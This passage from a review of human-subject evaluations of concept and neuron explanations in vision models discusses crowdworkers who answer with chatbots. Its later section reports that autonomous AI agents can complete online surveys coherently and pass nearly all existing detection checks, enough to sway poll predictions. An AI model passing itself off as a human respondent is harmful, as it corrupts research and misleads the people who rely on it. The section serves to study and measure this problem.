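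Researchers test concepts in text in much the same way. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people on Prolific picked the odd one out of four highlighted passages and rated concepts for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. Another 24 people took a simulatability test, which, unlike the first two tasks, involves the model.

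### Rating a concept with and without highlights

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, took a different approach to faithfulness and built a network that has to use its concepts. A component called a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at some layer as a mixture of a few concepts, drawn from a stock of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this mixture. They are of a special type whose output is an exact weighted sum of their input, so the score for class $k$ splits into one contribution per concept:

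$$S_k(x)=\sum_c w_{c,k}(x)\,u_c(x)$$

Here $u_c(x)$ is the strength of concept $c$ in the picture and $w_{c,k}(x)$ is its weight (the full formula also sums over positions in the picture). In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score. The weights depend on the picture, so removing a concept may not lower the score by exactly its contribution.

The human study tested the concepts themselves, not these contributions. Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten pictures that most activated a concept and rated how interpretable and consistent it was, from 1 to 5. The researchers sampled 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one, along with 60 individual channels of the original network for comparison. One group saw each concept with the relevant pixels highlighted, and another saw it without highlights. Participants found the concepts far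 more interpretable than the channels. But they did not have to name or match anything, so someone who rated a concept 5 may have had the wrong idea of what it was.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that highlights raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. This gain is hard to trust because the chart comparing the ratings covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlights. The 38 volunteers were split into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a concept. With so few ratings, some concepts will score low by chance and higher with a new group, even if the highlights are useless.

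Suppose every concept's true rating is 3, and the average of four ratings typically differs from that by half a point. The concepts that scored 2.5 or less would average about 2.2 in that group of ratings and 3 in the next, an apparent gain of about three-quarters of a point. The effect is smaller for real concepts because they differ in quality, but it could still account for much of the reported gain.

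Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the importance of concepts by computer, using eight pictures from each of 50 classes. When they deleted concepts in order of contribution, the network's score and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by either of two other measures of importance. In early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts was active in every picture. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent an average of all the activations.

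### From eight concepts to 32

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked people to work with concepts instead of just recognising them. (The second author is Sunnie Kim, who led the HIVE studies.) Their explanations are sums. One explanation of how a network recognises a golf course is:

$$2.61\,\text{grass}-1.94\,\text{building}+1.85\,\text{sky}-1.75\,\text{wall}+1.03\,\text{person}-0.87\,\text{road}+3.71$$

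Each word equals 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if not. A picture with only grass and sky scores $2.61+1.85+3.71=8.17$. The network should choose the scene with the highest total.

The 125 participants were all from Mechanical Turk. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see in a picture. The web page then worked out a total for each of four unnamed scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Two of these groups, with 25 people each, used explanations with 8 and 16 concepts, and the third, with 50 people, used explanations with 32. A fourth group of 25 saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

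| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not asked | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts as the list grew. The first column does not show how often they ticked absent concepts, so someone who ticked every box would score 100 per cent.

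Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example pictures, even though the conditions favoured concepts. The researchers used only pictures for which the sum gave the network's answer, so anyone who ticked exactly the right boxes was certain to get the right scene. They also calculated the concept groups' accuracy from the boxes participants ticked, not from the scene participants finally chose. The figure of about 64 per cent therefore measures how well people spot objects when a computer works out the scene from their ticks.

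However, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a real advantage. If the published standard deviations describe differences between participants, eight concepts could be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 20 points better than example pictures. Example pictures were clearly quicker, which agrees with the good results Sixt and colleagues got from a simple grid of example pictures.

At the end, participants chose how many concepts they would want in an explanation. A chart showed them that explanations that summed more concepts matched the network's answers more often. Eight concepts were chosen by 28 per cent of participants, 16 by 33 per cent, 32 by 21 per cent and 64 by 6 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent chose four.

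Ramaswamy and colleagues propose an upper limit of 32 concepts. This would change practice a good deal, since some existing methods use more than a thousand. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, because accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, nobody did the ticking task with more than 32, and 73 per cent of participants preferred 16 or fewer. The limit also makes explanations less faithful, since shorter sums match the network less often. Participants were mostly lay people, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list to avoid missing it.

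### Bathrooms, toilets and ice rinks

An explanation that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets suggests that it detects the toilet and infers the bathroom. To check how plausible this is, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as toilets from the activations of a standard network. They scored concepts, and scenes such as bathrooms, on a scale where 100 is perfect, adjusted for how common each one is. Bathrooms scored 43.3. The five main concepts in the explanation for bathrooms all scored lower: 39.9 for toilets, 18.8 for showers, 12.6 for countertops, 11.1 for bathtubs and 9.6 for screen doors. The median across all labelled concepts was 7.6, compared with 37.5 for scenes.

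They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a more reliable answer. If five independent detectors are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time. Low scores for the concepts are a reason to doubt an explanation, particularly when all its concepts are much harder to learn than the class, but they do not prove that the network ignores those concepts.

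In their other, more damaging test, they explained the same scene network twice, using two collections of labelled pictures. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. All of these are ordinary words, so a test of naming would not reveal that the two explanations disagree.

TCAV was affected too. The researchers computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts from each collection. The average similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, although both sets of vectors detected their concepts well in their own collection. Two analysts who agree entirely on what a chair is could therefore test "chair" on the same network, using different collections, and measure the effects of almost unrelated directions.

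### Taking the concept away

People may easily recognise a pattern that a network barely uses, or fail to recognise one that it uses heavily. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a network adds up points for three patterns and outputs "police van" if the total is at least 6.

| Pattern | People who agree on a name | Points | Total without it | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police logo | 29 of 30 | 5 | 3 | something else |
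| Asphalt | 28 of 30 | 0 | 8 | police van |
| Blend of shade and texture | 4 of 30 | 3 | 5 | something else |

A naming test would pass the asphalt and fail the blend, although the network uses only the blend. The asphalt has a real counterpart in pictures of police vans. Ghorbani and colleagues expected asphalt to form a coherent group because it appears in nearly all of these pictures, but ACE rated it unimportant. The blend's real counterpart is probably the FaCT concepts that were active in every picture. Deleting them ruined the network's accuracy, but a concept present in every picture is hard to name by looking for what its pictures have in common.

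To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to remove or change the concept and record what happens to the output. But removing a concept can leave the output unchanged even if the network uses it. For example, if either a logo or the word "police" is enough to produce the output, removing only one will change nothing, so researchers also need to remove both together.

The papers on ACE, ConEx and FaCT all run removal tests separately from their human studies, and none reports whether the concepts that people recognised or rated best were also the ones whose removal mattered most. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues were close to being able to check this, since they had ratings for 200 concepts in a network where they could calculate every contribution. They instead compared the ratings with an automatic measure of how alike a concept's examples are, and found a positive correlation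 for all 38 participants. This supports using the measure to estimate how legible a concept is, but not how important it is.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not run a removal test. They suggest using an image generator to make versions of a picture with and without a concept, and comparing the network's outputs.

Participants could take part in such a test by studying a set of concepts, then looking at a picture of a police van and predicting whether the network would still recognise it without the asphalt or without the logo. The researchers would then make each change, run the network and mark the predictions. Prediction tests such as the one in which CRAFT helped people anticipate a network's answers come fairly close to this, but they do not isolate individual concepts. The set of concepts would need to include some that everyone can name but the network ignores, because participants who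 assume that every concept they can name matters would get those wrong.

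## Crowdworkers checking descriptions of single neurons

Some programs describe what a single neuron in a network responds to, using a word or phrase such as "dogs". A neuron produces one number, its activation, for every picture. If the description is right, the neuron is active for every picture that contains a dog and inactive for all others. Researchers can get the activations by running the network, so they need people only to say which pictures contain a dog.

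### Why the top pictures are not enough

The usual test asks people for much less than that. Researchers show crowdworkers the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. If $b_i$ is 1 when picture $i$ is among the most activating ones and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is 1 when most workers see the concept in it, the score is

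$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

A picture outside the top group has $b_i=0$ and adds nothing to either sum. The score therefore doesn't depend on how many pictures match the description without activating the neuron, so a description that is far too general can get a perfect score.

Their example is a neuron that is active only for pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table also gives the correlation between the neuron's activation and each description.

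| Description | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Mammal | 1 | 0.45 |

The table uses "mammal" in place of the paper's "animal" because all six pictures show animals, and correlation is undefined for a label that never varies. "Pet" and "mammal" have the same recall, but "pet" has a clearly higher correlation.

Showing workers only the top pictures also hides weaker activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for an ibex, 6 for any other goat and 0 for everything else. The 20 most activating pictures may all show ibexes, so workers will approve the description "ibex" for a neuron that responds to goats in general.

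*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 ways of scoring descriptions. It starts from correct labels and either deletes half of them at random or adds as many wrong ones as there were right ones. A good score should fall in both tests. Recall fell for 99 per cent of neurons when labels were deleted, but for none when wrong ones were added. Correlation fell for over 99 per cent in both tests and was one of only five scores to pass. Correlation failed, however, when the researchers took half the pictures from the most activating ones and half at random, a common shortcut in work on language models.

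The test is easy to pass, because a fall of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough. Better evidence for correlation comes from neurons with a known role, such as those in the last layer, which each stand for one class. For these neurons, correlation ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones better than recall did, scoring 0.88 against 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

### Marking pictures instead of judging the neuron

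Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, built a crowdsourced test around correlation. A worker sees a description and 15 pictures, and ticks the pictures in which the concept is present. A computer then compares the ticks with the activations:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation for picture $i$, and $c_i$ indicates whether the concept is present. Bars denote means and sigmas denote standard deviations, both over all $n$ pictures.

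Workers never judge the model, so a description gets no credit for sounding convincing. This removes the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised about human judgements of faithfulness. But the test doesn't measure whether reading the description would help anyone understand the network better. The workers are there only to take measurements, so the main worries are how much they cost and how often they are wrong.

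Paying one worker to label one picture costs $0.004, including platform fees, so having three people label each of 50,000 pictures costs $600 for one description of one neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that checking a few thousand neurons could cost about a million dollars.

### Choosing which pictures to show

Labelling only a random sample of pictures costs less than labelling them all, but the sample can miss the concept being tested because most concepts are rare. If one picture in 1,000 shows an ibex, a random sample of 180 pictures will contain no ibex about 84 per cent of the time, and then the correlation can't be computed.

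Importance sampling deliberately picks informative pictures more often and corrects for this afterwards. The most informative pictures are those that contribute most to the sum above, so the ideal chance of picking picture $i$ is proportional to the size of its term:

$$q^*(x_i)\propto\left|\frac{a_i-\bar a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}\right|$$

$c_i$ is unknown until the workers answer, so the researchers substitute a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. To guard against bad guesses, they draw from the resulting distribution 80 per cent of the time and from all pictures with equal probability the other 20 per cent.

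Each sampled picture then gets a weight equal to its ordinary chance of selection divided by its actual chance. A picture that was 40 times as likely as usual to be picked gets a weight of 1/40. Every picture keeps at least a fifth of its ordinary chance, so no weight can exceed five, which prevents a single surprising picture from dominating the result.

When the researchers first reported the method in 2025, they estimated that it needed about 30 times fewer pictures than random sampling. They lowered the estimate to about 13 times in the version they presented at the 2026 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). The saving for a particular neuron depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept in its description. In a simulation with 180 pictures and no labelling mistakes, the method cut the average relative error from 68 to 9 per cent for the roughly half of concepts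 that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. The error was still 27 per cent for concepts on which SigLIP did little better than chance.

### Pooling unreliable answers

When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate can mean that most of the pictures workers tick don't contain it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures contain the concept and a worker is wrong 13 per cent of the time, the rate the researchers used in 2025. The worker correctly ticks 87 of the 100 but also ticks 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only 6 per cent of the ticked pictures contain the concept.

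Bayes' rule gives the chance that the concept is present when $k$ workers have all said yes. If $p$ is the chance before anyone answers and $\eta$ is the error rate, it is

$$P=\frac{(1-\eta)^k\,p}{(1-\eta)^k\,p+\eta^k(1-p)}$$

The CVPR version puts the error rate at about 23 per cent, which makes each answer worth much less:

| Workers who all say yes | Concept present, 13% error rate | Concept present, 23% error rate |
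|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |

Oikarinen and colleagues enter the probability as $c_i$, so a doubtful tick has little effect on the correlation. A majority vote would treat all six cases as a definite yes. For the starting chance $p$, they use either 5 per cent for every picture or SigLIP's estimate for that picture.

The estimated saving from pooling was about fivefold in 2025 and threefold in the CVPR version. The published method, which combines pooling with the sampling, is about 40 times cheaper than labelling random pictures and taking a majority vote. Most of that saving comes from the sampling. Pooling alone would need 25 times as many ratings as the two together.

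The formula assumes that workers err independently and at the same rate for every concept. Letting the rate vary between pictures and concepts worked slightly worse. But the researchers measured the 23 per cent on ten neurons that stood for ImageNet classes, whose names are fairly clear. Their main study included vaguer descriptions, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", and one method sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which workers cannot check against a picture because it names nothing visible.

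Workers agreed less in the main study than on the ten test neurons. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.40 on the test neurons but 0.27 and 0.19 on the two networks in the main study. Three of the researchers scored 0.77 when they labelled test pictures, so careless answers explain part of the disagreement among workers.

### Five ways of describing a neuron

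The study covered 200 randomly chosen neurons, 100 from a late layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Five methods each produced one description per neuron, making 1,000 pairs of neuron and description.

In 2025, two workers labelled each of 90 pictures per pair, at a total cost of $720. The researchers estimated that an equally accurate study would otherwise have cost $108,000. For CVPR, they used three workers and 180 pictures, which cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000.

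The methods differ in how they find a description. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but in this test it could use only one concept. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are also simpler than MAIA and DnD, which have language models write the description. The table shows correlations averaged over both networks. The 2025 figures also average the results from the two starting chances, which the other columns show separately.

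| Method | 2025 | CVPR, SigLIP starting chance | CVPR, 5% starting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first each time. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. They suspect that the language-model methods did poorly because they use only the most activating pictures, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because those descriptions vary more in quality. MAIA ran on GPT-4o and DnD on a small Llama 3.1 model, both from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current language models could do.

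The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on whether SigLIP's estimates are used as the starting chance. It was significantly better than every other method on both networks when they were used, but when every picture was given the same starting chance of 5 per cent, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer significant on either network ($p=0.06$ and $0.43$). The winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, so if SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain pictures, the same mistake can affect both the description and the labels used to score it.

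The researchers repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2 and got very similar results, but SigLIP 2 is a successor to SigLIP and may well make the same errors. They also invented three of the five methods, including the top two, though this need not have biased the workers, who saw only descriptions and pictures. The best-supported result, which doesn't depend on SigLIP, is that Linear Explanations beat INVERT, MAIA and DnD. It is unclear whether the method also beats CLIP-Dissect.

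On the ten test neurons, SigLIP's labels alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. The main study collected 540, so by that comparison human ratings alone were less accurate than SigLIP alone. The comparison favours SigLIP because it recognises things like ImageNet classes well, and workers may be more useful for unusual descriptions. Combining SigLIP's labels with human ratings was the most accurate option for a budget of this size.

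Even the best average correlation, 0.21, means that the description accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Labelling mistakes and yes-or-no labels, which cannot capture differences in activation strength, both lower the correlation, but many of the descriptions must also be poor.

Some neurons may have no good short description. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that a single neuron can respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns, and one ResNet-50 neuron in their study was active for both trains and invertebrates. Other neurons were much more selective, such as a ViT-B-16 neuron that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats and had a correlation above 0.5.

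### What a good description leaves open

The researchers acknowledge that their workers are not experts, which may favour simple descriptions. A worker can identify pictures of dogs but would struggle to identify "early osteoarthritis of the knee", even if that described a neuron exactly. The researchers suggest recruiting people who know the field to check specialised descriptions.

The test also covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the network's output. "Hospital tag" could describe a neuron very well even if the neuron had no effect on later layers, just as people can name concepts that the network barely uses.

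### Predicting activations without a description

People can also form their own idea of what a neuron responds to from example pictures. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this approach in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether larger networks have neurons that are easier to understand. They had reason to expect this because larger networks have room for a separate neuron for each feature, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

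Crowdworkers saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit (a neuron, or a channel of a convolutional network) and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new pictures activated the unit more. Their answers were checked against the network's actual activations, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The 18 examples were ordinary photographs in one version of the task and synthetic pictures in the other. A computer had adjusted the synthetic pictures step by step to make the activation as high or as low as possible.

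The researchers tested 84 units in each of nine networks, with 30 people per unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Unlike in the caption experiment, workers who saw photographs were generally more accurate when they felt more confident.

With photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. They did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the oldest, even though GoogLeNet has only 6.8 million parameters and the largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Training on 400 million pictures instead of one million did not help either. Synthetic pictures were less useful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on.

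Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit of scale. There was no sign of one, though, since the newer networks tended to score lower. Applying this finding to networks far larger than 89 million parameters would be extrapolation.

The 80 per cent figure also overstates how well the units are understood. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* groups this task with the scores that cannot reliably detect an overly general description. For example, someone who sees nine dogs and decides that a unit responds to animals in general will still correctly pick a dog over a car.

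Zimmermann and colleagues ran into the problem when they made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same examples but took the new pictures from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. A picture at that point still activates the unit more strongly than about 99% of pictures do. Accuracy fell steeply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic pictures. The distribution of activations had a single smooth peak and no separate cluster at the top, so the units were probably not responding to something different in the new pictures. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version.

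## When crowdworkers answer with language models

Experiments with crowdworkers assume that a person gives each answer. Chatbots gave little reason to doubt this in 2018, when workers judged captions and photographs, or in 2021, when they judged bird classifiers. Crowdworkers can now paste a question into a chatbot, which can often read pictures as well as text.

### One survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often crowdworkers used chatbots to answer a survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 people in the United States through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, all with approval ratings above 98 per cent. They flagged participants who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested that one had helped with the open-ended questions.

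| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% (estimated by hand) |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. The effects of length and of the request are unclear, because the three Prolific percentages represent four, one and zero people. With groups this small, the result would not have been statistically significant even if the request had stopped all chatbot use.

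Disabling pasting on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced chatbot use without improving the data. With pasting disabled, 29 per cent of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy.

Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used a chatbot, or distinguish people who used one to polish their grammar from people who let it write everything. On Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent of participants in the ordinary survey had closely related internet addresses, so the 49 accounts may belong to fewer than 49 people.

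The flagged participants' answers differed from the others in several ways:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of an open answer | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes in it | 4 | 1 |
| Average similarity to others in the group | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension question answered correctly | 67.4% | 90.9% |

The last row is surprising because all three chatbots Xu and Malkin tried got the comprehension question right. They suspect that participants used chatbots for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. But the rates above imply that 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others from Prolific. The table therefore compares the two platforms almost as much as it compares chatbots with people, and the comprehension gap may just mean that workers on Mechanical Turk were less attentive.

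*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9 per cent had submitted answers consistent with AI or other outside help. These participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In simulations, undetected cheating at this level shrank measured effects by 10 per cent and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30 per cent.

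Other figures for Prolific depend on what the researchers counted. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6 per cent of respondents said they used AI to write or choose answers, and about a fifth said they used it only for minor language corrections. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That is at best an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy and paste for other reasons.

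### What researchers notice and do

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. One hundred had collected free text from crowdworkers, most often to evaluate the output of models, and 44 of these had noticed answers written with a language model. This is a share of researchers, so it does not show how many answers were affected. People worried about the problem were probably also more likely to respond. (Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

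Forty-one of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or attention checks. After finding such answers, 57 per cent excluded them, 27 per cent kept them with a label and 14 per cent kept them without special treatment. Some did more than one of these. In 39 per cent of cases the researchers rejected workers' submissions, which is a harsh response to evidence that is often subjective.

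The signs they relied on may also be misleading. Twenty-eight of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion, but the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. That difference was not significant after correction, but it doesn't support treating speed as a sign of chatbot use, and fast workers may just be careless.

Whether chatbot use matters depends on the task. Among 120 researchers who gave an opinion, 14 said chatbot use was never acceptable. About half accepted it in some situations, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions, and a third accepted it in studies of language models or of how people work with them. A study of how people read an explanation needs the participant's own reading, so it is the kind of task for which Velutharambath and colleagues advise restricting AI.

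### How many respondents are fully automated?

An AI agent can take a survey on its own, without a person pasting in a chatbot's answers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that agents can complete surveys coherently and pass nearly all existing checks. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted outcome in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

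Researchers disagree about how often AI agents take surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of cases on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 per cent on every other platform. Even the detected responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of language models.

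Grace Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. In the study's preprint, between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, take the study as evidence that agents are already corrupting surveys.

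Part of the disagreement may come from the human failure rate. If 2.4 per cent of online participants also fail by mistake, and the tests catch every agent, a 6 per cent failure rate implies that about 4 per cent are agents. If online participants are less attentive and 5 per cent fail by mistake, the same 6 per cent implies only about 1 per cent, which is close to the low estimate. No plausible human failure rate explains 41 per cent, but people who consult a chatbot may also fail the tests without being agents.

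The low estimate comes from people with a stake in it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded the study and employs Gordon. It also reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people, but the trial used only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own, and others might be harder to catch. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, another platform with an interest in a low number, puts agents at less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic.

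Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than running a credible account for months on a platform that tracks its respondents. Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific. The evidence of agents on Prolific has also weakened. One research group suggested that bots had entered its Prolific data, but accepts in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its statistical markers could not establish this. For now, the low estimate seems more plausible for platforms that verify and track their respondents. Mechanical Turk looks bad by any measure.

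Low pay has probably helped keep agents out, since running one used to take money and effort. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents on a survey for which they had paid people £0.75. The six that used commercial models or services cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The other three combined free software with models that anyone can download. Apart from a suitable computer, their only cost was electricity, and they performed about as well as the commercial agents.

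In early 2026, Rilla and colleagues ran nine language-model agents 40 times each on a single survey. All nine differed from people much more in their written answers than in their ratings or timing. The study did not measure how many people use such agents, so it gives reason to expect more automated respondents but does not show that their number has already risen.

### What this could do to tests of explanations

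None of these studies involved saliency maps or concepts, so we can only infer what they mean for interpretability research. Written justifications are probably the most vulnerable. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that language-model use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work. Sixt and colleagues used written justifications to exclude people who had misunderstood the task. That check would probably exclude confused people who answered honestly but keep participants who submitted a chatbot's fluent justification. Comprehension tests after a tutorial have the same weakness if participants give the questions to a chatbot.

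Crowdworkers will find it less convenient to have a language model rate pictures or answer multiple-choice questions about them, but a model that can read images could do both. These answers would also contain no free text, which is where Rilla and colleagues found the clearest differences between models and people.

If people reading a map choose correctly between two options 60 per cent of the time, participants who instead use a model that is right 95 per cent of the time will raise the average score, and participants who click at random will lower it. The table shows the average in each case, using Xu and Malkin's rates for the two platforms as the share of such participants. Those rates may not carry over to questions about pictures.

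| Share of participants | They use an accurate model | They click at random |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Prolific) | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| 84% (Mechanical Turk) | 89.4% | 51.6% |

In the first case, the map looks more readable than it is. A baseline group would reveal some of this, because its members could use the model too. But if the model does equally well with and without the map, using it makes real differences between the groups look smaller. A true benefit of 10 points would appear as 9.2 points at the Prolific rate and 1.6 at the Mechanical Turk rate.

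Labelling pictures to check descriptions of neurons is different, because an accurate label is useful whether a person or a model provides it. The danger is that several workers may consult the same model. With the 23 per cent error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured, three independent workers who all say yes raise the chance that a rare concept is present to 27 per cent. If all three pasted in the same answer from a model with that error rate, the chance would be 3 per cent, the same as for a single worker.

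### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Some researchers replace the participants with language models on purpose. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used them to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. Their procedure has three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
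2. In most versions, it then studies example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes along with the concepts that mattered in each text.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without any explanation.

The score is the share of correct predictions, as in the human experiments by Colin and colleagues. The main advantage of using a language model is cost. ConSim used GPT-4o-mini to cover 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation and other settings for about $7, while Colin and colleagues needed about $50 to test one method on one dataset with people.

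The researchers ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under identical settings. Non-negative factorisation, the approach behind CRAFT, came first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, another way of splitting activations into directions. Principal component analysis and a close relative did worse than no explanation. Non-negative factorisation also came first in results from two Gemini models.

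This ranking partly agrees with the matching test by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, in which non-negative concepts also beat principal component analysis. The agreement is only suggestive because that test used image patches. *ConSim* states that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can stand in for people by repeating a human study of two kinds of explanation with seven models. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people varied between models and with settings such as the model's memory. One study is weak evidence for replacing human readers in general. Agreement among language models adds little, since they may share knowledge and habits that people lack.

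It is also unclear whether the models use the explanations. In *ConSim*, explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, apparently because it classified the texts itself. The researchers therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", and the explanations then clearly helped. But the test with anonymous labels is vulnerable to the label leak that Poché and colleagues found in their 2026 follow-up.

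The follow-up includes an example with the real names. For a classifier that had to separate dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against the class. Both methods led to the same average score, 71.2 per cent, although a human reader would surely find the first description more informative.

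Three of the four language models in the follow-up scored slightly higher with explanations, across several kinds of explanation, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower. Telling a model explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. The models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task better without them. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and including a control that only leaks the labels.

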